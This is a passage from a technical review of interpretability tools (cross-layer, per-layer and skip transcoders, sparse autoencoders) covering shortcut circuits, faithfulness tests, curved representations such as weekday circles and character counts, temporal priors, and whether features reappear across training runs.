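On the input above, t equals 1, and on the other 15 possible inputs it equals 0. One of its decoder columns writes e and h to the first MLP's output, and the other writes i directly to the second's. Twelve of the 16 inputs make at least one XOR true. With one such latent for each of them, the CLT reproduces both MLPs perfectly, but it is now a lookup table in which nothing reads e, f, g or h. It is also sparser than the true circuit:

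| Input | Active latents, true circuit | Active latents, lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Both XORs true (4 inputs) | 2 in the first layer, 1 in the second | 1 in the first layer |
| One XOR true (8 inputs) | 1 in the first layer | 1 in the first layer |
| Neither true (4 inputs) | None | None |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Per-layer transcoders could memorize the first MLP in the same way, but they would still need an active latent in the second layer to produce i. In the transcoder that the researchers trained, that latent read only e, f, g and h, as the original neuron does.

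Their trained CLT reconstructed everything perfectly and never activated a latent in the second layer. Its lookup table was more complicated than the one above. Four latents responded to the four inputs that make the expression true, and four others detected a false XOR and canceled the outputs that didn't apply. On average, about two latents were active, more than the table shows for the true circuit. The researchers had standardized the activations, so the counts aren't strictly comparable. Still, this run is better evidence that a CLT can skip a step than that sparsity alone made it do so.

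Their argument about the penalty is more general. The usual CLT penalty uses the joint norm of a latent's decoder columns, which favors shared latents, as in crosscoders. With columns of length 1 in nine layers, one shared latent has a joint norm of 3, while nine separate latents have norms totaling 9. The penalty also passes through a tanh function, which levels off, so extra columns add almost nothing to the penalty on a strongly active latent. The lower penalty is useful when one concept persists through many layers, but it applies equally to a latent that skips a real intermediate step.

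The researchers suggest, but did not test, penalizing each column's length separately or letting latents write only to the next few layers. A reader tried the first idea on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. This may be because the tanh levels off whichever way the lengths are added.

### Two explanations of one prediction

If CLTs take such shortcuts in language models, their early layers should have more active latents and contribute more to the output. The same researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. They also compared attribution graphs for public transcoders on Gemma-2-2B. Every layer of the per-layer transcoders contributed about equally to the predicted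 token, whereas nearly all the contribution in the CLT came from latents read in the first two layers.

The shortcut theory predicts both results, but correctly merging a persistent concept would also move its latent to an early layer. The two public tools also came from different teams, so their training differed in more than the decoders.

A closer comparison used the MIT software license, where Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph had two important groups of late latents, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs in general. This suggests that the model continues the list grammatically and uses its memory of the license to pick the verb. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the general verb latents. Its "sell" latents connected mostly to early latents that identified single tokens or fired almost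 everywhere, which suggests pure memorization.

The researchers found that the verb latents fired on 11 of 20 other texts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Steering against these latents made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a license the researchers made up. The original model therefore also responds to this direction outside the memorized text, which favors the per-layer account. However, this is only one example, and the researchers concede that the model might use a lookup table here. If it does, the intermediate step is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

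How well transcoders replace a model's MLPs doesn't settle which kind of transcoder is right. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that both kinds behaved very similarly as MLP replacements in an image model. The paper continued with CLTs because only they show contributions across layers, but that is the property in dispute.

### Memorized data points

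Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that the field underestimated how much changed when it moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE that reconstructs activations with understandable latents is a valid description of what they contain. A transcoder can reproduce outputs equally well on its training data but compute them differently from the model, so it may be wrong on other inputs. Matching the model after every layer limits how far the two can diverge. Similarly, two sorting algorithms are probably the same if their memory matches after every step. CLTs weaken this safeguard because a latent's contribution to a late layer doesn't have to depend on what the layers in between computed.

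Olah's example is a network that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate, which two ReLU neurons can do exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A coordinate is zero or, with some probability, a random number between −1 and 1. Trained on such data, a transcoder finds the two ReLUs for each coordinate. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical copies of the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an additional latent of the form

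p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which detects p and writes p. With λ = 1 and b = 2, it outputs exactly p when the input is p. One latent then does the work of three, so memorizing the point makes the code sparser. The ordinary latents for the three coordinates had rotated so that they no longer fired on p, much as a parent latent falls silent in absorption. The original network treats p like any other input. How strongly the transcoder memorized p depended on the product of the sparsity penalty and how often p was repeated.

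The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. If the first coordinate drops from 1 to 0.9, the true output becomes (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …). The memorizing latent by itself would output (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …). The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input is nudged, records exactly this kind of dependence. Olah therefore proposes adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

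‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Training can estimate this with less computation by testing random directions instead of computing the full tables. In the toy problem, the penalty removed the memorizing latent, though the three ordinary latents stayed slightly rotated. Olah calls the work very preliminary and warns that a transcoder could lower the penalty without becoming more faithful, by using latents that are barely active but have large weights. A perfect match may not be desirable either, because neurons in superposition take part in several features, which clutters the true Jacobian.

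*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of existing transcoders with those of the MLPs they approximate. On Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3. Latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely matched a single neuron scored as high on their own as the full transcoder, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05. In late layers, the MLP's most active neurons, with the rest set to zero, matched or beat the transcoder. Neurons have an advantage on this test because their own weights make up the MLP's Jacobian, and Olah's point about superposition means that the ideal score is below 1. Even so, 0.05 is very low for latents that are supposed to describe the MLP's computation.

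In two public CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that latents relying more on their cross-layer decoders were less similar to any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that several layers compute together would not match a single neuron either, so the correlation is also consistent with faithful connections.

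### Testing a circuit on the original model

An attribution graph is short, so a reader has fewer links to interpret and one missing latent is less likely to break the chain. Ameisen and colleagues treat the graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing latents' contributions inside the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph in Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit.

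Across many pairs of latents in the 18-layer model, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier latent. When the same changes were made in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement, their effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

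The most common form of this test could miss a skipped step. Because a CLT latent writes to several layers, Ameisen and colleagues change its contributions across a range of layers without recomputing the MLPs in that range. In the Boolean example, removing t's contributions from both layers sets i to 0, as the CLT's circuit predicts. A more revealing test removes only e and h and recomputes the second MLP. The CLT's circuit then predicts that i stays at 1, because t writes it directly, but in the original network i drops to 0. The researchers who built the example recommend this kind of test, which breaks the connection between two layers.

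Ameisen and colleagues describe their checks as coarse. They usually change whole groups of latents and report the layer range with the largest effect. The graphs also have gaps unrelated to skipping layers. Because attention patterns are fixed, the graph for a multiple-choice question shows that the model copied "B" from the correct option, but not how it knew which option was correct. For a jailbreak attempt with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were reconstruction errors, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

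One could also test for unfamiliar inputs on which the two mechanisms disagree. A reader of the Boolean experiment proposed trying inputs other than 1 and −1, and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about such cases. The lookup table above would fail this test. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the original network computes e = 2 and i = 1, while every latent in the table stays at 0.

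One of the researchers agreed that the test was worthwhile but did not accept it as a definition of faithfulness. Two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict outputs, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether a model carried out the intermediate steps of a calculation, or what will happen when they edit one of those steps.

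### Skip transcoders

Skip transcoders shorten the description in another way, by assuming that part of what an MLP does is linear. They add a direct path from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec z + W_skip x + b_dec

An ordinary transcoder has to use latents to represent any linear part of the MLP's computation. For example, it needs two latents to pass a number x through unchanged, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and one of them is active whenever x isn't zero. W_skip can represent the linear part without activating any latents, so it adds nothing to the sparsity penalty. But W_skip is a dense matrix with no individual units to label, and the designers of skip transcoders left a closer analysis of it to future work. In an attribution graph, influence that passes through W_skip would look like a direct connection between latents in other layers, with no node for the MLP that carried it.

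Better reconstruction does not guarantee that this linear part matters to the model's behavior. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLPs with their most active neurons and a trained linear correction to the output. The model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the correction was trained partly for that purpose. Adding a skip connection reduced the reconstruction error further but didn't bring the predictions any closer.

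A skip connection can also produce the kind of ambiguity in the multiplication example. The absolute value function has a second exact form:

|x| = 2 · ReLU(x) − x

A skip transcoder can therefore use one latent per coordinate instead of two, and it incurs a sparsity penalty only when x is positive. Its outputs agree with those of Olah's original network on every input. The Jacobians agree too, so matching them would not favor either description. Only an intervention on the network's own neurons would distinguish the two. If x is −0.5 and a researcher switches off the neuron that computes ReLU(−x), the original network's output falls from 0.5 to 0, but the skip transcoder has no latent that corresponds to that neuron.

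## Concepts that are curved or that build up over time

Almost all the tools described so far assume that a concept has one fixed direction in each model or layer, and that each token's activation can be decoded without looking at other tokens. But some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to lie on a curve. Others, such as who is speaking in a dialogue, build up or persist over many tokens.

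### Tiling a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to find circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate, for example, which day is three days after Friday.

Suppose the circle has radius 1 and is centered on the origin, so a day at angle θ has the activation (cos θ, sin θ). Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE that uses the plane's two axes needs four latents, one for each end of each axis. It can also use more. If n latents point in evenly spaced directions, the two nearest to any point can reconstruct it exactly, with an average L1 penalty of tan(π/n) / (π/n):

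| Latents on the circle | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

All three dictionaries describe the same circle perfectly, but the penalty falls as more latents are used, so training favors using more of a larger dictionary's latents on the circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on such a circle. Larger SAEs divided it into shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle. A researcher's count of "weekday features" would therefore depend on the dictionary's size.

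Tiling also uses up latents that could represent other concepts. Michaud and colleagues model training as dividing N latents among features, where the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). A feature with one direction needs only one latent, but a curved feature with n latents still contributes a loss proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, tiling common curved features more finely lowers the total loss more than learning rare features does. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

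Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether this happens in practice. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs fire. But in their model the slope equals −(1 + α), so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative.

Their strongest evidence against runaway tiling comes from data in which the distance from the center also varied, between 0.5 and 2. On this data, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a ReLU latent needs a negative bias to fire only on a short arc, and the width of that arc then depends on the radius. With a bias of −0.9, a latent fires within 26° of its direction at radius 1, within 63° at radius 2 and never at radius 0.5. Arcs that fit together at radius 1 therefore overlap at radius 2 and leave radius 0.5 uncovered. Features in real networks usually vary in strength,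 which should limit tiling. However, these tests used only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. TopK selects latents by angle, so varying strength may not limit its tiling as much.

### Curves in a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, replace the sum of feature directions with a sum of points on manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent one:

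| Representation | Latents that fire along the manifold |
|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group everywhere, with no more latents than the manifold has dimensions (two for a circle) |
| Shattering | A different latent, or very few, in each region |
| Dilution | Large, overlapping groups that change gradually, with no small group that is sufficient |

The limit for capture is slightly too strict. Two non-negative latents can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, so representing a circle around the origin takes at least three latents.

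Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. Each input combined points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of k from 3 to 25, and checked how well a few latents could reconstruct each manifold. Capture was best at a moderate k, and dilution increased as k rose further. The paper reports a best value near 4, but the latents formed the clearest groups at k between 8 and 16. The higher range is easier to explain, because the four manifolds in each input have about ten dimensions in total.

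They then trained five kinds of SAE (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. To find manifolds, they used prompts that varied one quantity, such as "They are {age} years old." Ages and temperatures formed lines, days a circle and years a helix. The model also uses these shapes. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the model's probabilities for the day names changed smoothly.

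None of the SAEs captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as the team added latents, even when there were already far more latents than dimensions. Each latent covered a limited region, and the regions overlapped. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. This is a sensible way to describe a year, but no single latent shows that the years form a continuous sequence.

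SpaDE tends to learn conjunctions such as "red triangle", and a similar result holds for curves. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces are always present together, prototypes that cover their combinations cannot also lie close to either manifold alone, unless the other manifold passes near the origin.

### Grouping the tiles

To study a tiled curve, a researcher first has to identify which latents belong together. Comparing decoder columns is an unreliable way to do this. If eight latents are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbors have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, and latents on opposite sides point in opposite directions. This also weakens another piece of evidence from Michaud and colleagues. They found few nearly parallel decoder columns in Gemma Scope, but their check would detect only very fine tiling.

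Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire together, using an Ising model from physics:

P(s) ∝ exp(sum over pairs of J_ij s_i s_j + sum over i of h_i s_i)

Here s_i is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The term h_i accounts for how often the latent fires, and J_ij measures the direct link between latents i and j after controlling for the others. Capture should give mostly positive links, because the whole group fires together. Shattering should give negative links, because each latent replaces another, and dilution gives a mixture.

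In a test on the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colors, days and temperature), the Ising links and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the groups best, while decoder similarity failed to separate them. This test covered only nine latents, though. Applied without labels to a BatchTopK SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The team still considers the grouping an unreliable workaround because many latents in real SAEs respond to several things.

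### Counting characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic worked out such a curve when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width and check whether the next word fits.

In a crosscoder with 10 million latents, ten responded to the character count. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. The team averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Two or three neighboring latents at a time reconstructed the curve well, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count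 changed where the model broke the line.

A standard linear probe would have missed the curve, because it predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over a huge range of vector lengths. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that keeps nearby counts distinguishable while using few dimensions.

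The curve also makes the next step easier to understand. Certain attention heads rotate it so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. They then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads use different offsets, because one head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. A description in terms of latents would split the same rotation into many separate interactions between count latents and width latents.

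### Is a tiling good enough?

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same representation, and they call the extra complexity of the latent description a "complexity tax". They needed the latents to find the curve. They had first tried probes and interventions without them and made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities the model tracked.

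They also found that dictionaries of different sizes learned count latents with very similar ranges. This is evidence against the worry that a larger dictionary always cuts a curve into smaller pieces. They suggest that the start of the line gives the tiling a natural reference point, which a closed circle would lack. Some splitting did occur, since several latents covered the same range of counts but responded differently to the line width.

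SAEs that tile a manifold differently may still give the same overall shape. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different kinds of SAE, individual latents matched poorly, but the latents' combined activations gave very similar coordinates along each manifold. Costa and Tolooshams add that overlap between decoder columns can reflect real relations between concepts, such as the order of the weekdays, so it isn't always interference to be removed.

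Researchers can therefore use a tiling if they know which latents belong to it and study them together, but they can be misled if they count each latent as a separate concept or interpret one in isolation. Tiling also makes steering harder, because strengthening one latent moves the activation in a straight line, which soon takes it off the curve.

Separate directions might describe weekdays better than a circle does. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions whether activations on natural text ever move around the circle between days. An activation that seems to lie between Monday and Tuesday may just be a Monday activation shifted by its context. If so, the same context should shift the other six days in a similar way. To test this, the paper takes 32,799 web excerpts that end in a weekday and substitutes each of the seven days while keeping the preceding text. If the shifts are similar, seven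 latents could describe the days without splitting up anything continuous. This argument would not apply to character counts, which take many more values.

### The prior that treats tokens as independent

Summed over a text of T tokens, the SAE loss is

loss = sum over t of [‖x_t − D z_t‖² + λR(z_t)]

where D contains the decoder columns and R is the sparsity cost. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, interpret this as Bayesian inference. Minimizing the loss gives the most probable codes if reconstruction errors are Gaussian noise and the codes have the prior

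P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The prior has the same factor for every token, and no factor depends on another token. Under this prior, the concepts at each position are therefore independent of the rest of the text, and their expected number is the same at the start as at the end. In a passage about Harry Potter, a "wizard" latent is no more likely on the fiftieth token than on the first.

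Codes can be dependent even when the prior treats them as independent. If fifty activations in a row contain "wizard", the "wizard" latent has to fire on all fifty to keep the reconstruction error low. The prior matters when several codes fit an activation about equally well, which is common when there are more latents than dimensions.

Lubana and colleagues measured how activations in two language models depart from this prior:

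- **Number of concepts.** The intrinsic dimension of the activations, a rough measure of how many concepts are needed to describe them, rose steadily with position in the text. In artificial data whose statistics do not change over time, it stayed nearly constant.
- **Dependence on context.** Up to 80% of the variance in an activation lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations. Some of this is automatic, because 500 vectors span a sizable part of a space with a few thousand dimensions.
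- **Drift.** The correlation between activations a fixed distance apart changed with their position in the text.

The rising dimension is a particular problem for SAEs with a fixed sparsity limit, k. Lubana and colleagues prove that if k is no larger than the local dimension of the data, an accurate SAE must switch latents between almost identical inputs. This is another form of tiling, and it should get worse later in a text. A conference version of *Priors in Time* reports that SAEs recover concepts less well and reconstruct activations less accurately as a text goes on. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the developers of Gemma Scope had also found early tokens easier to reconstruct.

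### Separating context from new information

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts:

x_t ≈ D p_t + D n_t

An attention layer computes the "predictable" code p_t as a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the "novel" code n_t from what is left, x_t − D p_t. Only n_t has to be sparse. "Predictable" is a somewhat loose term, because the current activation helps determine the weights. The method still assumes that the novel codes are independent over time, which the team acknowledges may be false.

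On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 73% of the variance in activations on stories, compared with 72% for a BatchTopK SAE, and the two were equal on web text and code. The comparison isn't at equal sparsity, since p_t can use any number of latents.

The two codes separated slow changes from fast ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictable code had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing part of the activations, and the novel code had a similarity of 0.19. Ordinary SAE codes had a similarity of about 0.36 to the slow part and 0.54 to the fast part. In 50 synthetic stories, predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events, whereas ordinary SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by the word itself. In dialogues, only the predictable code clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

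Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. The predictable codes related the parts of these sentences in nearly the same way as in unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat", while the ordinary codes changed considerably.

Some of these results follow from the design, because a code that mixes information from earlier tokens will tend to change slowly and look similar within an event. A running average of ordinary SAE codes would be a useful control, since it would have the same smoothness without any training on context.

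An editing experiment is stronger evidence. The team gave the model a long random walk through a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, so the model could learn which words were neighbors only from the walk. The predictable codes reproduced the graph's layout more clearly than the others. For four of nine nodes, replacing the last token's predictable code with that of another node changed the model's next-word predictions as the graph implies. Edits to the other codes never had this effect.

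Temporal Feature Analysis also has practical limits. In some training runs on Llama, the predictable code went unused and the novel code took over, until Lubana and colleagues switched from TopK to BatchTopK. The predictable code also stopped dominating at a layer about 81% of the way through Llama. They suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer needed. If so, ordinary SAEs may have suitable priors for those layers.

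### What remains in the reconstruction error

Structure that an SAE cannot represent may partly end up in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Engels and colleagues fitted the best linear map from the activation x to this error. They call the part it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. An SAE with no latent for a feature would produce linear error, because a linear map can estimate the feature's strength from x.

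In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Wider SAEs had less of this linear error. In middle layers, however, the remaining nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0. Both kinds raised the language model's prediction loss in proportion to their size. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well and had less interpretable latents than one trained on the linear error.

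An SAE can produce nonlinear error even when every feature is linear, so this error alone doesn't show that concepts are curved. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, a feature of strength 0.4 leaves an error of 0.4, while features stronger than 0.5 leave none, and no linear function of strength fits both. A limit on the number of active latents also cuts off weak features, however wide the dictionary is. That would explain why nonlinear error stays constant as the dictionary widens at a fixed L0, and why Engels and colleagues found that it falls when L0 rises.

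Replacing the encoder with a search for better codes reduced the nonlinear error very slightly, so a weak encoder is not the main cause. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the model reduced the error more, which suggests that some of the missing information is easier to extract before later layers transform it. Curved concepts may not appear in the error, since four latents can reconstruct a circle perfectly.

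Linear error may be a better place to look for context that builds up over a text. Engels and colleagues infer from it that SAEs largely miss some large linear subspaces. These subspaces could plausibly hold information that is present on most tokens and needs many latents, because a sparsity limit discourages an SAE from representing it. Checking whether the activations of earlier tokens predict the error would test this directly.

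## Whether repeated training finds the same features

If a dictionary describes the network, training the same tool again should give the same dictionary. Researchers test this by training two SAEs on the same activations, with different random starting weights or different numbers of latents, and checking how many latents appear in both.

### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 30,000 in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) use the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents so as to maximize their average cosine similarity, once for encoder rows and once for decoder columns. They call a latent "shared" if it has the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time, and an "orphan" otherwise.

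Agreement between runs shows that the features aren't due to chance, but they may still be artifacts of the training loss. For example, every run might learn the same absorbed latents. Disagreement doesn't prove that the features are wrong. If a network has 100,000 features and each SAE learns a random 30,000 of them, two runs will share only about 30% of their latents even though every latent is correct.

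### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both, and only the starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Among nine such SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

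Wider dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. The rarest latents were the least likely to reappear. Some orphans were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that researchers would want to know about.

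Researchers disagree about how the sparsity rule affects consistency between training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that on GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found TopK more consistent than standard SAEs in the settings they chose, and reached a consistency of 0.80 on language model activations. That figure is an average similarity, not a share of matched latents, so it would also be 0.80 if 60% of latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Ablating Archetypes* that Paulo and Belrose have suggested that different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the conflict.

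Some of the disagreement between runs may come from stopping too early. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with SAEs trained on 500 million:

| Training activations | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
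| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million, reconstruction was already close to that of the full run, so it gives little indication of whether the latents have settled. The percentages may also be higher than fully independent runs would produce, because the runs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

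Orphans may also be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one SAE has latents along the three coordinate axes, and another has latents along (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. These directions are also perpendicular and span the same space. But no latent in one SAE has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so all six count as orphans.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that, across several models and SAE designs, individual unstable latents did not reappear across training runs but were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that did. Most unstable latents responded to rare surface patterns in the text, and removing one had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. The stable latents carried most of the useful signal. Researchers can therefore put more trust in latents that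 reappear, and may need to study unstable ones as a group.

### Different dictionary sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of changing the number of latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by "stitching", which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper calls it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent repeats information that the smaller SAE already represents, so it should replace its counterparts there instead of joining them. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 Small the paper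 classifies a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel compared with an SAE half its size. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping the others. Both operations improved reconstruction on average, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

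One way to test whether latents are atomic is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of the first. In a larger version of the colored shapes example, with ten colors and ten shapes, a dictionary of conjunctions has 100 columns, each the sum of a color direction and a shape direction. A meta-SAE with 20 latents, two active at a time, can reconstruct all 100 columns from the separate colors and shapes.

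The real meta-SAE had 2,304 latents for the 49,152 columns of a GPT-2 SAE, and used about four for each column. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives canonical units, and advise choosing the size that works best for the task.

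The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence against atomic latents. A meta-SAE with about one latent for every 21 columns has to reconstruct them from shared parts, whether or not the network uses those parts. It explained 55% of the variance in the columns, so much of what distinguishes "Einstein" from other latents may lie in the remaining 45%. The directions for "dog" and "cat" could also share an "animal" component even if the network uses each as a single concept.

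Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their two text-embedding models, about 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Common features were the most likely to persist. Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on different collections of text, such as one based on Wikipedia and one without it. These SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, usually gave almost no matches. But principal component analysis has no random starting point, so this comparison would not detect any similarity between the SAEs that came from shared starting weights.

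These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues. The 70% amounts to about 2,900 directions, only 2% of the largest dictionary. A large SAE can contain most of a small SAE's latents along with many others of uncertain status.

The two teams disagree about whether small or large SAEs contain the basic units. Leask and colleagues describe latents in large SAEs as combinations of those in small ones. Peng and colleagues describe some latents in small SAEs as "molecules" made of the "atoms" in large ones. Their example is a latent that fired on both mathematical transforms and the Transformers film franchise. The largest SAE represented the two separately. Both teams may be right about their examples. Cosine similarities show that directions are related, but not which ones the network uses as units.

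### Stability that comes from the design

Researchers can make runs agree without making them more accurate. In an extreme case, they could use the same starting weights every time and barely train. Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs, has a milder version of this problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one random seed for all the SAEs in the set. Paulo and Belrose therefore suspect that an earlier study's success in matching latents across the layers of Gemma 2 depended on the shared seed.

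The archetypal SAE is the most prominent attempt to build in stability. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict the decoder to directions that are mixtures of real data points:

D = WC

Each row of C is a representative activation, the center of a k-means cluster of activations, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. Every row of D is then a weighted average of these centers and lies inside their convex hull. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance outside the hull. On the vision model DINOv2, matched directions from different runs of the relaxed version had an average similarity of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Reconstruction quality was almost the same.

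Brzozowski and Chung, who also developed aligned training, traced this agreement to initialization. In the reference code, W starts as the identity matrix, so D starts as C. Because k-means gives every run the same centers, the decoders are identical before training begins. They distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs that start out different become more similar during training. Only stabilization shows that the runs reached the same result because of the data.

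They separated the two effects by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means start. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched directions, so lower numbers mean closer agreement:

| SAE and starting point | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, k-means | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, k-means | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE with the k-means start agreed most closely across training runs, so the archetypal constraint was not necessary for stability. The constraint also reduced the variance explained on Pythia-160M to 76%, compared with 91% for the ordinary SAE with the same start.

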